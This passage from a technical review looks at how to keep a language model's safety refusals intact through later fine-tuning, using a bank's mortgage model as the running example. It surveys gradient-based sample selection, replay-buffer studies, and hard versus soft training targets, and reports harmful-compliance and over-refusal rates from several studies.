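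Habibi and colleagues flagged examples that mainly affected the wrong features, and human raters reviewed them. Fine-tuning without the examples the raters rejected gave 84.0% accuracy on 200 test prompts, compared with 79.5% for fine-tuning on all 200 examples. The difference is nine prompts in a single run, and the study did not test removing examples at random. The original model scored 85.0%, so the better selection mostly avoided damage from fine-tuning, specifically extra refusals of harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues did not scale the gradients to equal length, because doing so reversed the expected order of the refusals and the ordinary answers.

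### Which new examples do the damage

Some of the mortgage examples may weaken refusals more than others, and removing those could reduce the need for anchors. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples using only the size of the gradient, ‖∇L(z)‖, measured on the original model before fine-tuning. This uses only the pull from the influence formula, so it requires no test input or H. From Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions, they selected the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, the 3,000 closest to the median, or 3,000 at random. The table gives the rate of compliance with 520 harmful requests.

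| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

They then fine-tuned models on four tasks in sequence. Qwen's average harmful-compliance rate was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random fifth, 10.2% with the fifth whose gradient sizes were nearest the median, and 8.4% with the fifth that had the smallest gradients. Using less data was not the main cause of the two larger reductions, since the random fifth lowered the rate much less. Across three models, training on the examples with the smallest gradients instead of those near the median lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Limiting the size of each training update, a standard precaution, only reduced Qwen's rate to 31.2%.

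The high-gradient examples were mostly classification and short factual questions, not questions about dangerous subjects. Their answers averaged 12 tokens, compared with 202 for the low-gradient group. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to a mismatch in format, because the original model would have written much longer answers. Averaging over fewer tokens may also account for part of the twelvefold difference they measured. If the gradients of individual tokens were unrelated, averaging over 202 tokens instead of 12 would by itself make an example's gradient about four times smaller.

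A mismatch in format would fit Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers does much less damage than training it on human-written ones. In that case, instead of discarding data, the bank's engineers could have the original model rewrite terse mortgage answers in its usual style, unless the bank wants the model to learn terse answers.

### Choosing anchors with influence scores

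Influence scores computed on the original model rank anchors poorly. Soft-target anchors produce no gradient until the model changes, so they would all score zero. With hard labels, borderline requests and labeling mistakes get the largest scores. Keeping only helpful examples would exclude many of the mistakes if the test labels were correct, but it would still favor borderline requests whose labels push the model to one side.

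The scores would be more informative if the engineers first fine-tuned a trial copy of the model on the mortgage data without anchors, then calculated the influence of each soft-target anchor at the new weights. Each anchor's pull would then be p − p₀, so the ranking would depend on which behavior had changed. The logistic regression example suggests that borderline anchors would rank higher after a small shift and clear-cut ones after a collapse. This follows from the formula, but it still needs testing on refusals in a language model.

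Influence scores can also help set the quota of anchors for each topic. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, fine-tuned two models to follow content-moderation policies that conflicted with some of their existing decisions, and measured how strongly the new examples influenced each of those decisions. Decisions with low scores tended to stay the same. In six of eight conditions, the scores separated unchanged decisions from changed ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the same holds for refusals, the bank should use more anchors for the topics that its mortgage examples influence most.

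Barreto and colleagues also tried changing the policy through the system prompt alone, and found that the models were least likely to change their decisions about the most clear-cut content. Changing the prompt doesn't change any weights, so this result is only weak evidence about fine-tuning. But it agrees with Hacohen and Tuytelaars's finding that networks rarely forget what they learned early, and it is a reason to check whether a clear-cut refusal is at risk before using an anchor to preserve it.

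After choosing one anchor, the engineers should recalculate the scores of the rest. Adding the chosen anchor's curvature to H lowers the score of any near-duplicate, because the anchor already limits movement in the same direction. The engineers should keep the test inputs fixed and separate from the anchors, since adding chosen anchors to the test inputs would raise the scores of near-duplicates, as in Sun, Mu and Hua's analysis.

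## What replay experiments show about forgetting

Replay experiments measure the effect of anchors, which influence scores only estimate. Researchers train a network on one task, store a few examples, train it on another task and test how well it still performs the first. Outside alignment, these experiments provide the evidence closest to the bank's situation, although nearly all of them use image classifiers.

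### How researchers measure forgetting

In the usual setup, researchers divide the classes of a dataset into tasks, which the network learns one at a time. A fixed-size replay buffer holds images from earlier tasks. After each task, the researchers replace some of the stored images with images from that task.

Researchers can test the network in two ways at the end of training. In task-incremental learning, they tell it which task each test image comes from, so it only has to distinguish the classes within that task. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes it has seen, which is harder because it also has to separate old classes from new ones.

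The final score is usually (a₁ + … + a_T)/T, where aᵢ is the accuracy on task i after training on all T tasks. This average includes the newest task, so a replay buffer can raise it by preserving old behavior or by interfering less with new learning. Tests of an anchor bank would ideally measure these two effects separately.

The default way to fill a buffer is reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. Once a buffer of size b is full, the n-th example enters with probability b/n and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. Each earlier example was in the buffer with probability b/(n − 1) and remains after this step with probability 1 − 1/n, so it is also in the buffer with probability b/n. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) tested the method on agents that learned a series of tasks by trial and error over 900 million frames. Reducing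 the buffer from 450 million frames to 50 million made almost no difference, and reducing it to 5 million increased forgetting only slightly.

### Fast-learned examples and slow-learned ones

Hacohen and Tuytelaars split CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 classes and trained ten ResNet-18 networks on them, at first without a replay buffer. They counted an image from the first task as remembered if the network classified it correctly at the end of both tasks. The networks usually remembered the images they had learned quickly, but often forgot the slowly learned ones as soon as the second task began. The correlation between an image's learning speed and the share of networks that remembered it was 0.995.

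That correlation between learning speed and remembering is higher than it would be for single images, because Hacohen and Tuytelaars grouped the images by how many networks remembered them and averaged the speeds within each group, which hides most of the variation between images. Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions, since a test image that a network never learned to classify has a low learning speed and can't count as remembered. Still, the pattern recurred on CIFAR-10 and part of Tiny ImageNet, and in networks with half or a quarter of the width and depth.

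Networks trained with replay also forgot hard examples before easy ones. The experiments used buffers of 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 randomly chosen images, equal to 4%, 12% and 40% of the first task's data. Networks with larger buffers remembered most of what networks with smaller ones did, along with some harder images, which they had learned more slowly. A larger buffer therefore stops forgetting sooner, before it reaches the easier examples.

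### Storing examples of intermediate speed

One might conclude that the buffer should hold the slowest-learned images, since those are the most at risk. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found that images of intermediate speed did best. Their selection method has three steps:

1. Record the learning speed of each training image during the old task.
2. Discard the fastest q% and the slowest s% of the images.
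3. Fill the buffer at random from the rest.

They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of q and s. Discarding images at both ends helped with small and large buffers alike, and a wide range of settings beat uniform sampling. With a 4% buffer, the best results came from leaning toward fast-learned images, and with a 40% buffer from keeping more of the slow ones. (Some figure captions in the 2024 version state the opposite for small buffers, but the text is consistent on this point.)

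The next table gives the average accuracy on both tasks, in percent, for two-task versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental setting. The GSS method picks examples whose gradients point in different directions, which tends to favor slowly learned images.

| Selection | CIFAR-10, 4% stored | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 4% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
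| Highest entropy | 84.4 | 94.6 | 64.3 | 77.9 |
| GSS | 85.3 | 95.6 | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| Herding | 88.4 | 94.5 | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Intermediate speed | 89.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 | 80.6 |

The method beats random selection by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the gains are far larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.1 points for both methods. The largest gain, on CIFAR-100 with a 4% buffer, is the least certain because the standard errors there are 7 to 9 points. The method also has two settings to tune, while random selection has none.

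Of the selection rules in the table, high entropy comes closest to storing borderline examples, and it did worse than random selection in all four columns. Herding, which favors typical images, did better than random selection with the small buffers and worse with the large ones. GSS did the reverse. Which method does better seems to depend more on the share of the data in the buffer than on the number of images per class. A 4% buffer on CIFAR-10 and a 40% buffer on CIFAR-100 both hold 200 images per class, but herding beat random selection in the first case and did slightly worse in the second. If the bank has several thousand old safety examples, its 100 anchors are a small share, and this evidence suggests they should lean toward clear-cut examples.

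The best mix hardly depended on what the network learned next. Hacohen and Tuytelaars followed the same first task with different sets of classes, with judging how far an image had been rotated, and with images whose labels were random. The same values of q and s did well each time, so the researchers could choose both using the rotation task, without any data from the real second task. With values chosen this way, the method improved all the replay algorithms they tested.

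*Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2025), the final version of the paper, calls the method Speed-Based Sampling. The figures above come from the 2024 version, which calls it Goldilocks. The method needs a record of the original training, which the bank doesn't have.

### Storing typical examples

Herding entered continual learning through iCaRL, a 2017 method that classifies an image by finding the class whose stored examples have the nearest average features. Such a classifier benefits from a buffer whose average matches the class average. Shaul-Ariel (2024), in *Tiny Memory Experience Replay in Class Incremental Learning*, tried another selection rule in iCaRL. That rule beats herding by over a point in ordinary replay with the same 300-image buffer, but it lowered accuracy in iCaRL. So iCaRL's success is weak evidence for herding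 in models that don't classify by averages, such as language models.

The other rule is TEAL, which *TEAL* (2024) introduced for very small buffers. It adapts TypiClust to replay by clustering each class separately, using the network's features. It selects images in rounds, with more clusters each time, and stores them in the order it selected them. When the buffer has to shrink, TEAL removes the most recently selected images first, so the last images left in a class are its most typical.

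Shaul-Ariel added TEAL to plain replay (ER) and two more elaborate versions of it (XDER and ER-ACE), and tested them on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, in the class-incremental setting. The table gives each algorithm's final accuracy in percent, first with its usual selection rule and then with TEAL.

| Images in buffer | Per class at the end | XDER | ER-ACE | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 28.0 → 31.1 | 24.4 → 31.1 | 10.3 → 10.2 |
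| 300 | 3 | 42.0 → 45.1 | 35.4 → 41.3 | 14.8 → 18.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 48.0 → 50.3 | 40.7 → 46.0 | 18.2 → 22.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 53.7 → 55.0 | 48.2 → 51.9 | 26.7 → 28.6 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 57.7 → 58.8 | 56.0 → 58.7 | 36.5 → 38.2 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 59.9 → 60.4 | 62.6 → 64.8 | 49.0 → 52.9 |

For XDER and ER-ACE, choosing better images helps most with one to three images per class, and the gain shrinks as the buffer grows. With 100 images, plain replay scores about 10%, and choosing better images doesn't help. A network that knew the ten newest classes perfectly and had forgotten the other 90 would get the same score. Selection can only help if the training method gives the stored images enough weight to preserve some earlier learning.

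Shaul-Ariel also compared selection rules in a simple replay model. TEAL beat random selection by almost 3 points with 300 to 500 stored images and by about 2.5 with 1,000 to 2,000. It beat an uncertainty-based rule by 3 to 4 points, but that rule also aims for variety, so the comparison doesn't test borderline examples alone. Herding overtook TEAL between 500 and 1,000 images. Storing the images closest to the class center still scored 1.5 to 2.5 points below TEAL with larger buffers, probably because those images resemble one another.

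On CIFAR-100, TEAL's advantage shrank faster as the buffer grew when Shaul-Ariel gave the network each image's task. With XDER, TEAL added 2.8 points with 100 images in the buffer, 1.0 with 300 and 0.1 with 500, compared with 3.1, 3.1 and 2.3 without this information. On Tiny ImageNet, it added about 4 points with one or two images per class, more than it did without the task information. So with the smallest buffers, typical images help even when the network doesn't have to distinguish old classes from new ones. This setting is closer to the bank's case, because the bank's model learned both refusals and answers before the mortgage data arrived.

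The old model's own features may be a poor guide to which examples are typical. Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026), in *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, point out that a network trained to separate its current classes compresses every difference that doesn't help with that, including some that will matter later. They therefore measure coverage in two sets of features at once, the classifier's own and those of a network trained without labels. Their method looks for the buffer L of a given size that maximizes

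α₁·|U₁(L)| + α₂·|U₂(L)|,

where Uₘ(L) is the set of examples within a fixed distance of some stored example in feature set m, and αₘ is the weight of that feature set. Adding whichever example increases the total most, one at a time, is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet this did better than using either set of features alone, especially with small buffers. For the bank, the equivalent would be to combine the model's internal activations with a general text embedding. The activations might place all fraud requests close together because the model refuses them all, while the embedding would still distinguish invoices from identity theft.

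Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, take the use of typical examples to an extreme. They store one artificial image per class, adjusted until its features lie close to the class center, and perturb it during later training to create varied copies. The perturbation suggests that a single typical example is not enough in their method without some artificial variation.

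### Choosing what to replay from a larger store

Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, studied how to choose which stored examples to train on at a given moment, which is a separate problem from deciding which examples to keep. They assumed a fairly large buffer and a limited number of training updates, because storage is often cheaper than computing time. The same may be true for the bank. Old requests take up almost no disk space, so if the limit of 100 is there to limit training time, the engineers could keep thousands and change which ones they use as training goes on.

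GRASP trains on typical examples first and harder ones later. Within each class, it picks an example with probability proportional to 1/d, where d is the example's distance from the class center. It then adds the largest distance in the class to the chosen example's d, so that it is less likely to pick the same one again soon. If a class has three examples at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the most typical one has a 57% chance of being picked first. Once it is picked, its distance becomes 0.5 and its chance drops to 21%, while the chance for the example at 0.2 rises from 29% to 53%.

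Among the rules that Harun and colleagues compared GRASP with was maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), which looks for the stored examples that the next update would harm most. It makes a trial update on a batch of new data and ranks each old example x by the increase in its loss,

L(x; θ − η∇L_new) − L(x; θ),

where θ is the current weights, η the step size and L_new the loss on the new batch. It then undoes the trial and trains on the new batch together with the examples at the top of the ranking. Unlike a margin computed in advance, this score responds to what the new data are actually doing to the model.

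The comparison used a network that had already learned features from 100 ImageNet classes and then learned 200 more classes in four sessions. Every rule drew on a buffer filled the same way and used the same number of updates.

| Rule for choosing what to replay | Final accuracy, limited buffer | Final accuracy, all old data stored | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 69.06 | 73.65 | 0.33 |
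| Closest to class center | 68.60 | 71.99 | 0.33 |
| Random, balanced by class | 68.11 | 72.62 | 0.32 |
| Most harmed by new data (MIR) | 67.93 | 71.35 | 1.74 |
| Closest to the decision boundary | 67.85 | 72.07 | 0.41 |
| Smallest margin | 67.61 | 72.59 | 0.41 |
| Farthest from class center | 67.59 | 71.89 | 0.33 |
| Highest loss | 64.55 | 68.89 | 0.41 |

Borderline examples and the examples most at risk both did slightly worse than random ones here. The differences are mostly half a point or less, too small to rank the rules in the middle of the table confidently. Random selection did notably well. Harun and colleagues tested 12 rules besides GRASP and the two kinds of random selection. Only two beat balanced random selection with the limited buffer, and none did with all the old data available. MIR also took more than five times as long to train, and in that time random selection could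 have made many more updates.

GRASP's advantage is small, but it held up in larger tests. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a limited buffer, GRASP reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for balanced random selection, averaged over three runs. With 1.02 million updates, it did slightly better than random selection did with 1.53 million. It also beat random selection in five of six task orders when BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to classify news, reviews and other texts. This is one of the few replay results on language.

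Harun and colleagues think hard examples disrupt the network's existing features early in a session, while easy ones let it adjust more gradually. In their measurements, the features of old images drifted least under GRASP (0.13), more under random selection (0.17) and most under rules that select examples by interference (0.23 for MIR). But GRASP changes both which examples the network sees and their order, so these results don't show that order alone made the difference. The bank could easily test the effect of order by using the same 100 anchors in two runs, once in random order and once with the clear-cut ones first.

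Random replay did worse in *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), a study of language models that developers update to correct individual errors. The paper describes the results of random replay as unsatisfactory and highly variable, and presents a separate model trained to forecast which old examples an update will cause the language model to get wrong. The variability is a particular concern for a bank that will fine-tune once and deploy the result, because one unlucky draw could leave out a topic even if random anchors are as good as selected ones on average. This is another reason to give each topic a quota.

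### Sampling toward the boundary

The most direct recent argument for boundary examples comes from research on methods that store no old data. These methods keep only a summary of each class, usually the average and spread of its features, and generate artificial features around that average during later training. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, argue that these artificial features cluster near the class center, where the network is unlikely to make mistakes, and leave the regions near other classes uncovered.

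Their remedy is to move each artificial example toward its nearest "enemy", an example of a different class in the current batch. If p is the old-class feature and e the enemy, the new example is

λp + (1 − λ)e, with λ between τ and 1,

where the lower limit τ is always above one half. The example keeps the label of the old class. The limit ensures that it stays closer to p than to e, and so on the correct side of the estimated boundary. Xu and Krawczyk report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks for a system that combines this sampling with a loss that gives recently stored classes extra weight.

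These buffers contain fewer borderline examples than the term "boundary sampling" suggests. If τ were one half and λ uniform, half of the examples would lie no more than a quarter of the way from p to e, and only a few would be right next to the boundary. The method spreads examples from the middle of the class outward, so its results are better evidence for keeping a mixture of clear-cut and borderline examples than for keeping borderline examples alone.

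The enemies also mostly belong to new classes, so the boundary that Xu and Krawczyk protect didn't exist when the network learned the old class. This may be one reason why storing low-margin images has done badly in class-incremental tests. An image that the old network found hard to place between "cat" and "dog" may be far from the "truck" class that arrives later. The bank's boundary between refusing and answering already exists, so a borderline request does lie where the mortgage data could shift that boundary. But the arrival of new classes can't be the full explanation, because high-entropy images also did worse than random ones in Hacohen and Tuytelaars's task-incremental tests, where only the old boundaries mattered.

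### Hard for the wrong reasons

Replaying hard examples probably fails in some cases because of bad data. In the earlier logistic regression example, an update that lowers the logit for refusal by 1 raises the loss on the borderline request (logit 0.2, stored with a refusal) by 0.57 and the loss on the clear-cut one (logit 4.6) by only 0.02. But suppose someone had stored a harmless request with a refusal by mistake, and the model rightly gives it a logit of −4.6. The same update would raise its loss by 0.99, so MIR would replay it first. High-loss selection has the same weakness, which is consistent with its last place in Harun and colleagues' comparison.

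*Memory Population in Continual Learning via Outlier Elimination* (2023) addresses this at the storage stage by removing an example if most of its neighbors in feature space have other labels. That would catch many labeling errors, but it would also remove real boundary examples, whose neighbors have mixed labels by definition. The memory bank would then lack boundary pairs that may be worth keeping.

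Tracking how the network forgets examples may separate the two better than any single difficulty score. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) reports that existing scores give similar values to rare, complex and mislabeled examples. The study trains a network on one part of a dataset, continues training on a second part, and records how soon the network forgets each example from the first. If the bank relabeled its old requests using the original model, it wouldn't need this method to deal with wrong labels, but it might still want to tell rare requests from complex ones.

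### What a buffer can rescue

Even with perfect labels, the examples most likely to be forgotten may be poor choices for a small buffer. Suppose each old behavior has a logit s in favor of the right response, and new training lowers every logit by 4, or by 3 with a small buffer. The buffer then saves only behaviors with s between 3 and 4, on which the model was originally 95% to 98% reliable. Behaviors below that range are lost even with the buffer, and those above it would survive anyway. A larger buffer that limits the drop to 1 saves every behavior with s between 1 and 4, including those on which the model was originally only about 73% reliable.

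If learning speed roughly tracks s, this explanation fits Hacohen and Tuytelaars's findings that networks forget slowly learned images first and that larger buffers preserve progressively slower-learned ones. It also explains why their best buffers left out the easiest and hardest images, and favored easier ones when the buffer was small. The explanation assumes that stored examples mostly protect inputs of similar difficulty, which is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

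By the same arithmetic, borderline anchors work better if the damage is mild. If the new training would lower logits by only 0.5, behaviors with logits above 0.5 are safe without anchors, and only those that were 50% to 62% reliable are at risk. Most replay experiments involve much more severe forgetting. Plain replay on CIFAR-100 lost nearly everything with 100 images in the buffer, whereas fine-tuning a language model on harmless data usually leaves most refusals in place. The severity of the forgetting may therefore explain part of the preference for typical examples in this literature.

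*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) distinguishes deep forgetting, in which a network's features no longer separate the old classes, from shallow forgetting, in which they still do but the output layer draws the boundary in the wrong place. Training a new linear classifier on the features can undo shallow forgetting. Very small buffers were enough to prevent deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took disproportionately large ones, because many different boundaries fit a handful of stored examples equally well. The earlier Llama 3 result looks like shallow forgetting, since the fine-tuned model complied more often but still separated harmful from harmless prompts internally. If so, almost any 100 sensible anchors might preserve the bank model's internal distinction between fraud and fraud prevention, and the choice of anchors would mainly affect where the model draws the line.

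The bank's engineers can find out which case they are in before choosing anchors. They could fine-tune one trial copy of the model on the mortgage data with no anchors and another with 100 random anchors balanced by topic, then compare refusal rates on old requests that neither copy trained on. The requests that only the second copy still refuses show what a buffer of that size can preserve. Hacohen and Tuytelaars's tests with different second tasks suggest that the result might also hold for the next fine-tuning dataset, but they didn't set out to compare mild and severe forgetting, and a dataset that does much more damage than the mortgage data might need easier anchors.

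## What an anchor is trained to reproduce

After the bank's engineers choose a request as an anchor, they must decide what the model should learn to produce in response. An image classifier's replay buffer usually stores the correct class with each image, but a language model's buffer can store several kinds of target for the same request, and these targets can change the model in very different ways.

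### Possible targets for one request

The engineers could pair the request for a phishing email aimed at pensioners with a supplied answer, such as a refusal from a public safety dataset, or with the original model's own answer, generated once and stored. Both answers are hard labels, because training raises the probability of one particular text. The engineers could instead use a soft target, which records the original model's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in an answer.

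Soft targets still have to be computed on some text, because a model's next-token probabilities depend on the words so far. The original model doesn't have to have written that text. If the text is a refusal from a public dataset, training on the soft targets preserves how the original model would continue from each point in that refusal, including any tendency to stop refusing and help.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combine supplied answers and soft targets in one loss:

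L = L_new + β·L_answers + α·L_soft.

Here L_new is the usual loss on the new task, and L_answers is the same kind of loss on the anchors' supplied answers. L_soft is the mean squared difference between the current model's logits and the original model's along those answers. Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. The weight β controls how strongly the model learns the supplied answers, and α controls how strongly it keeps its original outputs.

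### Supplied answers and soft targets compared

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado set α and β to 0 or 1 in all four combinations to measure each target's effect separately. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the same 500 anchors accompanied all three. Of the anchors, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. The requests and answers came from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. The researchers used only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

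The table shows percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmful-compliance rate is measured on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The over-refusal rates are measured on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 500 from OR-Bench-hard and 250 from XSTest.

| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
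|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | With supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B | With soft targets | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | New tasks only | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | With supplied answers | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
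| Llama 3 8B | With soft targets | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | With both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Training on the new tasks alone moved Mistral's boundary toward answering, so harmful compliance rose and over-refusal fell. Supplied answers moved it much further toward refusing, well past its original position. Mistral complied with almost no harmful requests but refused two thirds of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-hard. Soft targets kept both rates within about 5 points of the original model's, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, which was the original model's main fault.

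Llama, by contrast, rarely complied with harmful requests but refused 72.4% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-hard. Training on the new tasks alone cut that refusal rate to 11.1% but also led to many more harmful answers. Soft targets returned both rates to about their original levels. A developer who wanted Llama to refuse fewer harmless requests would therefore have lost that improvement.

Adding soft targets reduced the over-refusal that supplied answers caused. On Mistral, supplied answers raised over-refusal on XSTest by 25.2 points when used alone, but by only 9.4 points when soft targets were also present. They lowered harmful compliance by 68.6 points alone and by 39.6 points alongside soft targets. The second drop was smaller partly because soft targets had already brought the rate down to 46.7%, leaving less to remove.

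The contrast between the two targets also appeared with other random seeds and, in a single task order, with Gemma 2 9B. Scores on the new tasks were similar in every condition, so the anchors did not prevent learning. Without anchors, Llama's final harmful-compliance rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across six task orders and was highest when the science questions came last. With both targets, it was at most 2.1% in all six orders. How well a method preserved the model's internal "refusal direction" did not predict how often the model complied with harmful requests.

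Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried only one nonzero value for each weight. The two losses are on different scales, so equal weights don't necessarily give them equal influence. A smaller β might have moved the boundary less.

Changing the mix of anchors had a smaller effect than changing the target. In two task orders, the researchers trained Mistral with both targets on 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests instead of 350 and 150:

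| Task order | Harmful requests in buffer | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code | 70% | 8.3 | 58.8 | 17.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 50% | 13.8 | 48.0 | 16.0 |
| Summaries, code, science | 70% | 6.7 | 64.6 | 17.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 50% | 7.9 | 50.0 | 16.8 |

The equal mix lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. But over-refusal was still nearly four times as high as in the original model, so balancing the buffer did not offset the effect of the supplied answers.

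### Why supplied answers can move the boundary

The large effect of the supplied answers is surprising because Mistral had already refused every harmful request in its buffer, and in the logistic regression example, a refusal label on a clear-cut request barely changes the model.

Many of the requests may not have been clear-cut. If the filter relied on one response per request, it would have let through some that Mistral refused only half the time. Mistral complied with about half of HarmBench, so it seems likely that there were such requests. Training on a supplied refusal makes the model much more likely to refuse a request like this, and each anchor appeared nine times in training, three times per task.

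The wording of a supplied answer can also be improbable even when the behavior is nearly certain. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time and nearly always begins with "I'm sorry", while the supplied refusal begins with "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 2%, the pull on that token is 0.98. Training then changes the model's wording, and because the same weights also affect whether the model refuses, it may change which requests the model refuses.

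Some evidence suggests that the wording of the response matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into the refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and the explanation. The refusal statements contributed to false refusals. Training on the explanations alone made false refusals less common and rarely made the model less safe. The study attributes this to stock phrases encouraging a model to rely on superficial cues in the request.

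The choice of requests may have added to the problem. The harmful anchors were direct requests, while the harmless ones imitated the elaborate style of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A model could fit both groups by refusing any short, alarming request, which would include "How can I kill a Python process?" Harmless examples that match the harmful ones more closely might prevent this. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples matched to the features that trigger refusals gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 general instructions.

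It also matters who wrote the helpful answers. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests, they included ordinary helpful answers to limit over-refusal. Replacing answers from an outside dataset with checked answers from the model itself cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in one version of the training and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Harmful output rose modestly. All of these answers were hard labels, so hard labels don't always cause as much over-refusal as they did for Mistral. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored their models' own responses while filtering the anchors but didn't train on them, so their comparison can't separate the effect of using hard labels from that of using someone else's words.

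### Context, author and form

*InstructReplay* separates these effects, though for general abilities, not refusals. The study fine-tuned three models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about engineering or biomedicine. Standard fine-tuning lowered scores on five general benchmarks by 28.1 points on average. The models picked up the terse style of the new answers, and their median response to instruction-following prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that required no written answer, barely changed.

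To prevent this, the researchers had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions once. They then mixed these answers into the fine-tuning, one for every new example, with soft targets. The average decline fell to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. Further runs changed the replayed text or the target:

| Replayed text | Target | Average decline on general benchmarks | Gain on new facts |
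|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Answers from the new domain | soft | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Model's own text, written without a prompt | soft | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Dataset's answers to general instructions | hard | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Model's own answers to general instructions | hard | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Model's own answers to general instructions | soft | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The context made the largest difference, as it did for the IFEval scores mentioned earlier. The answers from the new domain were short and covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the others, which may explain part of their poor result. Using the model's own answers instead of the dataset's reduced the decline from 7.5 to 3.1 points, and changing from hard to soft targets then reduced it only to 2.4. For the bank, this suggests that soft targets on mortgage answers would do little to preserve refusals of fraud.

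The form of the target could matter more for the bank than it did in this study. With 32 replayed answers in each of 300 steps, each model trained on each saved answer about once. One sampled answer is a noisy record of a model's behavior, but the noise largely averages out over 9,600 long answers. The bank would probably reuse its 100 anchors many times, so the model could learn their exact wording. The problem is worse for a borderline request, because a single sampled answer trains the model toward one side, as in the logistic regression example. *InstructReplay* did not test whether safety behavior survived.

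*Forgetting in Language Models* found that the choice between soft targets and hard labels mattered much more when the text came from outside the model. The researchers taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on science and general-knowledge questions. They replayed either excerpts from another model's public training data or text that Llama wrote when given only a start-of-text marker, such as the openings of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Soft targets almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Hard labels on the outside text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of writing as well as Verilog.

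Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results fit this pattern. They also computed soft targets on supplied answers. Training on these targets kept the model's behavior close to the original, whereas training on the same answers as hard labels changed it greatly.

Text written without a prompt worked well for Llama, but in *InstructReplay* performance still declined by 9.2 points. The training setups and tests differed. Llama's tests measured knowledge, while most of *InstructReplay*'s required the model to follow instructions and write out an answer. Refusing a request is closer to the second kind of task, and text written without a prompt would seldom contain a request for a fake invoice. Such text is therefore a poor substitute for the bank's old requests, though it might supplement them.

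No target can preserve everything if the model lacks room for the new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* shows this with a 6-million-parameter model that was trained on English until it was almost saturated, then fine-tuned on Spanish. The model could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the weight on replay determined the balance between the two. This tradeoff was much weaker in larger models trained on less text per parameter.

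Developers with access to a model's internals can also train it to keep its features stable. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 tasks in sequence while replaying the same 1,000 general texts with different targets. Without replay, the model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 38.3%. With replay, the final score was 50.5% using hard labels alone, 51.0% using hard labels and soft targets, and 60.7% using hard labels and a penalty on changes to the last layer's features.

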